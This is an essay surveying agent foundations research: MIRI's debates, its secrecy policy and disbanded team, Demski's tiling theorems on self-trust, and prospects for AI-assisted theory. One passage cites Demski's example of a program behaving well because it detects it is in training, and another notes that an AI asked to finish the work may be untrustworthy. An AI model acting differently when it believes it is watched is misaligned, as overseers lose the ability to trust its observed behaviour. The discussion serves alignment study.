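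Dewey estimated that mature HRAD research had about a 20 per cent chance of helping significantly if researchers did little other alignment work, and about a 10 per cent chance given the other work he expected them to do. He thought a system that learned to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising. He still favoured funding some HRAD research because few others would pay for it.

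Soares replied that AIXI is a poor test, since it mostly combines ideas AI researchers already had. He preferred the examples of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify and understand their methods even when no program carries out the full Bayesian calculation, and Soares hoped a theory of logical uncertainty would be useful in the same way. This answers the point about computation fairly well, because a theory can guide a designer without running on the machine, but it doesn't answer Dewey's worry that the first advanced systems may work in ways the theory's concepts don't describe.

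Dewey also questioned whether developers would stay confused by default. He argued that if a lack of basic theory causes many unexpected problems, some of them should appear in earlier, weaker systems, where researchers who care about alignment could notice them. He made an exception for treacherous turns, which would not show up early.

### Other ways to become less confused

Someone can accept the case for deconfusion and still prefer another way of achieving it. Rice and Manheim attribute to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, the argument that safety research on machine learning also makes people less confused, so agent foundations may not be the best route. In his own comment under the post by riceissa, Ngo takes a somewhat different position. He is very excited about deconfusion and expects it to end in an imprecise theory, but he doubts that precise technical research is the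 way to get there, and would like the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

Nobody replied to Ngo there, though Bensinger's comment on the same post comes close to an answer. He expects that using mathematics to study reasoning will also improve people's informal descriptions of it, partly by showing them that they had the wrong concepts. Logical induction fits this expectation, since the lasting benefit Soares saw in it was informal. This one case doesn't show that mathematics works better than cognitive science, which nobody has tried on these problems to the same extent.

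### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, had largely stopped working on decision theory by 2012 because the work seemed to help people building unsafe AI as much as those building safe AI. If better concepts of agency make AI easier to build, they could leave less time to make it safe. Dai also doubted that a safety team could tell when its theory was finished, since Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction had both looked right at first and later turned out to be incomplete. When someone asked why he was then listed for a MIRI workshop, Dai answered that he had conflicting motivations and was really curious where the participants would take decision theory.

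Because of this danger, MIRI announced in its 2018 update that most new results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them. Soares used two comparisons to explain why it is hard to know in advance which results are safe to share. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, so the square root of a number between 2 and 3 is given as between 1.41 and 1.74. This guards against hidden errors but does nothing to make computers faster. If work on alignment produces ideas like that, MIRI should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Ideas of that kind might help everyone build more powerful AI, and it could take years to find out which kind a new idea is.

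Soares had another reason for secrecy. He and his colleagues had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought when they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to publish, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at retreats.

The policy partly answers Dai. It lowers the chance that a dangerous idea spreads, but it doesn't help anyone recognise one, and useful results must eventually be released if developers are to use them. Soares expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get outside criticism and persuade donors that the work was worth funding. It also delays the spread of clear concepts from one person to everyone else, which was what made deconfusion attractive. Soares didn't think much was lost by waiting, because he saw MIRI's current ideas as at best like Faraday's journals, which most scientists could skip until Maxwell had turned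 them into equations.

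## How can such research be judged, and has it produced results in time?

Nobody can judge agent foundations by the AI accidents it has prevented, because Demski and Garrabrant did not aim most of their problems at particular accidents. A sceptic will want other evidence that the research is on the right track. Most fields that study something real get this evidence from experiments, but agent foundations researchers rarely run any.

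### Judging a theory without experiments

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains why he has no experiments planned. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and he has never felt that his next step was an experiment. Nobody has built the powerful agents he wants to understand, and he thinks it would be far too dangerous to build them to get data. He thinks existing AI models can't substitute for them because they don't yet show the phenomenon he studies. He believes that people already have enough information about agents but don't understand it.

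His comparison is with computability theory, the mathematics of what a machine can compute at all. Computation doesn't depend on what the machine is made of, so once mathematicians had a good definition of it, they could prove important results without checking them against hardware. *Agent foundations* suggests that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory without knowing about transistors.

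Altair also describes Alan Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was trying to settle a question of David Hilbert's in pure logic, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction fits the argument of "Embedded Curiosities", because it means that a useful theory came from work on a puzzle. But the comparison is also weak because agent foundations has no agreement like the one computability theory reached in the 1930s. Turing, Alonzo Church and others defined computation in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This was a strong reason to trust the concept before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Altair admits that agent foundations researchers are still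 working out which mathematical objects to study.

The longest reply came from an anonymous critic who does not work on AI safety. The critic pointed out that Altair could test a theory of agency on humans, who are intelligent and behave like agents in some respects, and on current AI models, which are easy to question. If the theory doesn't apply to either, it may not apply to the first powerful AI systems. The critic quoted Soares, who expects those systems to be a tangle of mechanisms with no clearly separate goal. They also argued that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the rest, so a few famous successes are weak evidence of how often such work proves useful. The critic added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory.

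Aysja answered that many basic scientific concepts began as philosophical or mathematical thinking, citing Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate can be worth accepting if the successes are valuable enough. The critic replied that those theories succeeded only because scientists then tested them with experiments, corrected them and discarded the mistaken ones.

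Both are right about part of the process, since thought can produce a concept that only observation can confirm. Altair more or less accepts this. He said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he will look for ways to apply a theory once he has one that makes strong claims. After more than three years he didn't have one, and he thought it might take a few more years. He told another commenter that he wants a theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That is hard to reconcile with his view that current models don't show what he is studying. If the finished theory is supposed to cover current models, they are a sensible place to look for counterexamples now.

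Demski gives a better reason for not relying on experiments alone in *Abram Demski*, his page at MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. He argues that intelligent agents can break otherwise reliable patterns, often deliberately. For example, a program might behave well because it has detected that it is in training. This supports using theory as well as tests, but theories still need to be tested.

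One commenter, Cole Wyeth, did predict that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, at forecasting data drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution, which gives more weight to the output of shorter programs. He reported that they apparently do. The result suggests that an idealised theory can describe something about real AI systems. But Solomonoff induction is the prediction method behind AIXI, so the experiment tests the dualist theory that *Embedded Agency* found inadequate and does not test any of the proposals for replacing it.

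Richard Ngo, whose older arguments the critic had quoted, commented under the essay that he now holds something close to the "rationality realism" he used to criticise. He thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, was less sure. He thought a theory of agents might look like computability theory, or like the study of complex systems, where people prove some neat results but have to observe and simulate the rest.

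### MIRI's decision

In his 2018 comment under *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant wrote that agent foundations is more likely to help if many years remain before AI becomes very powerful. One of his reasons was that the research was meant to be the start of a long journey.

In June 2024, MIRI announced that it was parting with its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team, but as AI advanced, they grew more pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's sponsorship, before they decided on a full separation.

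They praised the team's work, and their stated reason was a forecast about time, so the decision doesn't show that the ideas were wrong. It is still evidence about the research's prospects, because Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work well and had good reason to hope it would succeed. MIRI's 2020 statement that a research push had "largely failed" concerned a programme it began in 2017, not agent foundations.

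Demski lost his job in the same change. In August 2024 he wrote that he would mostly continue as before, with a main programme on trust between agents and a broader effort at deconfusion. He also wrote that secret research at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out. He found it hard to see how secret results would do any good, and he thought the lack of outside feedback had slowed the work significantly. Soares had defended secrecy partly on the grounds that it let researchers think more freely. Demski's experience counts against the policy, though other team members may have had a different experience.

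### Demski's theorems about trust

In his main research programme, Demski studies when an agent that could rewrite itself would keep its desirable properties, such as a safeguard against harming people. He says that the properties it keeps "tile", because they repeat from one version to the next. In this work, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't modify that version given the chance. This is a more exact form of the robust delegation problem.

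Earlier work mostly dealt with agents that act on what they can prove, and it ran into Löb's theorem, which also causes trouble in the five-and-ten problem. Such an agent would like to know that whatever its successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, that system would have to prove its own reliability, and by Löb's theorem it could then prove every statement, including false ones. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use this fact to prove what are, to their knowledge, the first published tiling theorems for updateless decision theory.

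Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. A policy π specifies what the agent will do after every possible observation, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to its original beliefs.

1. Take a policy π that includes self-modification. For example, a robot changes its own circuits with a soldering iron.
2. Construct a second policy, eff(π), in which the robot only pretends to use the iron and afterwards behaves exactly as the altered robot would have behaved.
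3. Assume that the world is fair, so that results depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. The two policies then have the same expected utility, E(u | π) = E(u | eff(π)).
4. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, and the agent never strictly prefers to change itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. The agent settles everything in advance with a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict, and no powerful agent could realistically plan that way.

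Their second theorem is about an agent that chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but creates a new problem. For example, an agent might have to press a red or a green button on two occasions, forgetting its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too and get only $5. Such an agent has a reason to rewrite itself as one that plans both choices together.

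The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. Under this assumption, the agent again never strictly prefers to change itself. But the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, which Demski and colleagues call "bold and unjustifiable". They then try other assumptions that require the agent to reason more realistically about its own decisions.

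This suggests that readers can judge the research before anyone can test it, by checking what each theorem assumes and whether the assumptions become more realistic from one paper to the next. By this standard the work is making progress but is at an early stage. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice.

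Demski has continued in this direction. In *Coherent Care* he looks back on two papers and tries to narrow down his ideas for the next theorem. Another description of his research at MATS proposes using two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress, and asking when one should trust the other. In a more speculative project, he guesses what advice the finished theory would give and looks for machine learning research that could use it now.

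Garrabrant's work on factored sets is a mathematical approach to inferring the order of causes and effects. *Factored space models* (2024) continues that work and examines causality between levels of abstraction. In 2026, Altair and two co-authors published an analysis of world models in ideal reward-maximising agents. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites their analysis and belongs to related research on what any sufficiently capable agent must be like.

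There has also been progress on the problem that AIXI can't exist inside the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) credits Fallenstein and colleagues with a class of environments that can contain other agents of a modified AIXI type. A later variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own behaviour with a weighted mixture of the policies it might be following, ζ = Σ ω(π)π. But it keeps these beliefs separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it models itself without treating itself as part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* presents a framework for agents that do treat themselves as part of the world. The paper is about learning among several agents, so MIRI's older work has been useful for a different problem, though only in theory so far.

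### Leaving the work for AI to finish

These results are a long way from practice. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues that this is not a reason to stop, though it looked like one after MIRI's decision. If AI systems soon become able to do alignment research, people will have to tell them what to work on. An unfinished theory can serve as part of that instruction, even if humans would have needed decades to complete it. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth studying. Nesov therefore recommends making as much partial progress as possible before AI systems can do this research, even if timelines are short, particularly in agent foundations and decision theory.

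A commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, accepted that some preparation is better than none but guessed that short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. The research also takes time away from work on the safety of existing systems, and if the theory is mistaken, it could lead future AI researchers in the wrong direction.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing each timeline by its probability and by how much good a strategy would do in it. Suppose long and short timelines are equally likely, and a piece of theory is worth 10 units if timelines are long. By Charbel-Raphaël's guess, it is worth 1 unit if they are short, so its average value is 5.5. Nearly all of that value comes from the long timelines, so Nesov's argument would add little.

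Nikola Jurkovic argued that AI researchers inside a company will follow the priorities of its leaders, who may not respect agent foundations. John Wentworth answered that anyone can use the models companies sell to the public. Lucas Teixeira objected that the companies control most of the computing power and would probably keep more of it for their own research once AI could do research well.

Another commenter objected that the AI asked to finish the work may be untrustworthy. This objection is awkward for agent foundations, because Demski's programme is about when such trust is justified. The objection has less force where humans or software can check the AI's answer.

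The evidence so far on handing research over to AI is mixed. Arcadia Impact's *Lessons from building an automated research scaffold* (2026) reports that software its alignment team built to speed up its own research failed to do so, though it revealed useful examples of how automated research goes wrong. One team's tool is limited evidence of what AI can do in general, but it suggests that capable models don't automatically make alignment researchers faster.

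### Proving theorems and finding concepts

In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A researcher whose colleague used language models at least once a day on average answered that they worked best as an improved search engine. They could find a known fact and sometimes combine several into a proof, but for anything novel they were "almost always useless", because they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense. Someone later asked about two newer models, Fable and Sol, and was told that they were better at what earlier models already did fairly well, but that it was still unclear whether they had improved at the rest.

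Mathematicians had a very different experience. That same month, the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (Simon Willison, 2026). OpenAI then used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had gone unsolved for more than half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, according to Willison.

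Each of these problems came with a precise statement of what the model had to prove, so others could check the proof. Agent foundations researchers are often still looking for such a statement. In the five-and-ten problem, proof-checking software would accept the agent's proof but could not detect that the agent misuses the proof as a prediction.

Better theorem-proving should still help. A researcher could quickly find out what follows from a proposed definition and discard it sooner if the consequences are absurd. In Demski's work, an AI could look for the weakest assumptions under which an agent trusts itself, and a person could then judge whether those assumptions are realistic. Some people who work on tiling have complained that models invent convincing false proofs, a problem that formal proof checking directly addresses.

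*Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored, already works somewhat like this. It studies players who fail to coordinate with their own future or counterfactual selves, much like the agent with the two buttons, and its author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. In an interview that Willison quotes, Terence Tao expects humans to do the creative parts of mathematics and AI to do most of the technical work. If he is right, a lack of good concepts will limit progress in agent foundations more than a lack of proofs. But AI may also learn to find concepts, and its record on stated conjectures gives no reason to think that it can't.

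### Capable agents without a theory

Meanwhile, without a settled theory of agency, companies have built AI agents that carry out long tasks. Demski and Garrabrant expected that capabilities research could succeed while people remained confused. They also expected that this would leave developers in a bad position, which is harder to check.

Even if they were right about that, agent foundations might not have put developers in a better position. Stronger monitoring and better tests might help developers more, without any new account of counterfactuals or self-trust. Agent foundations also had not produced a finished method that developers could use, since the theorems that Demski and colleagues proved still rest on assumptions that nobody knows how to verify for a real AI system.
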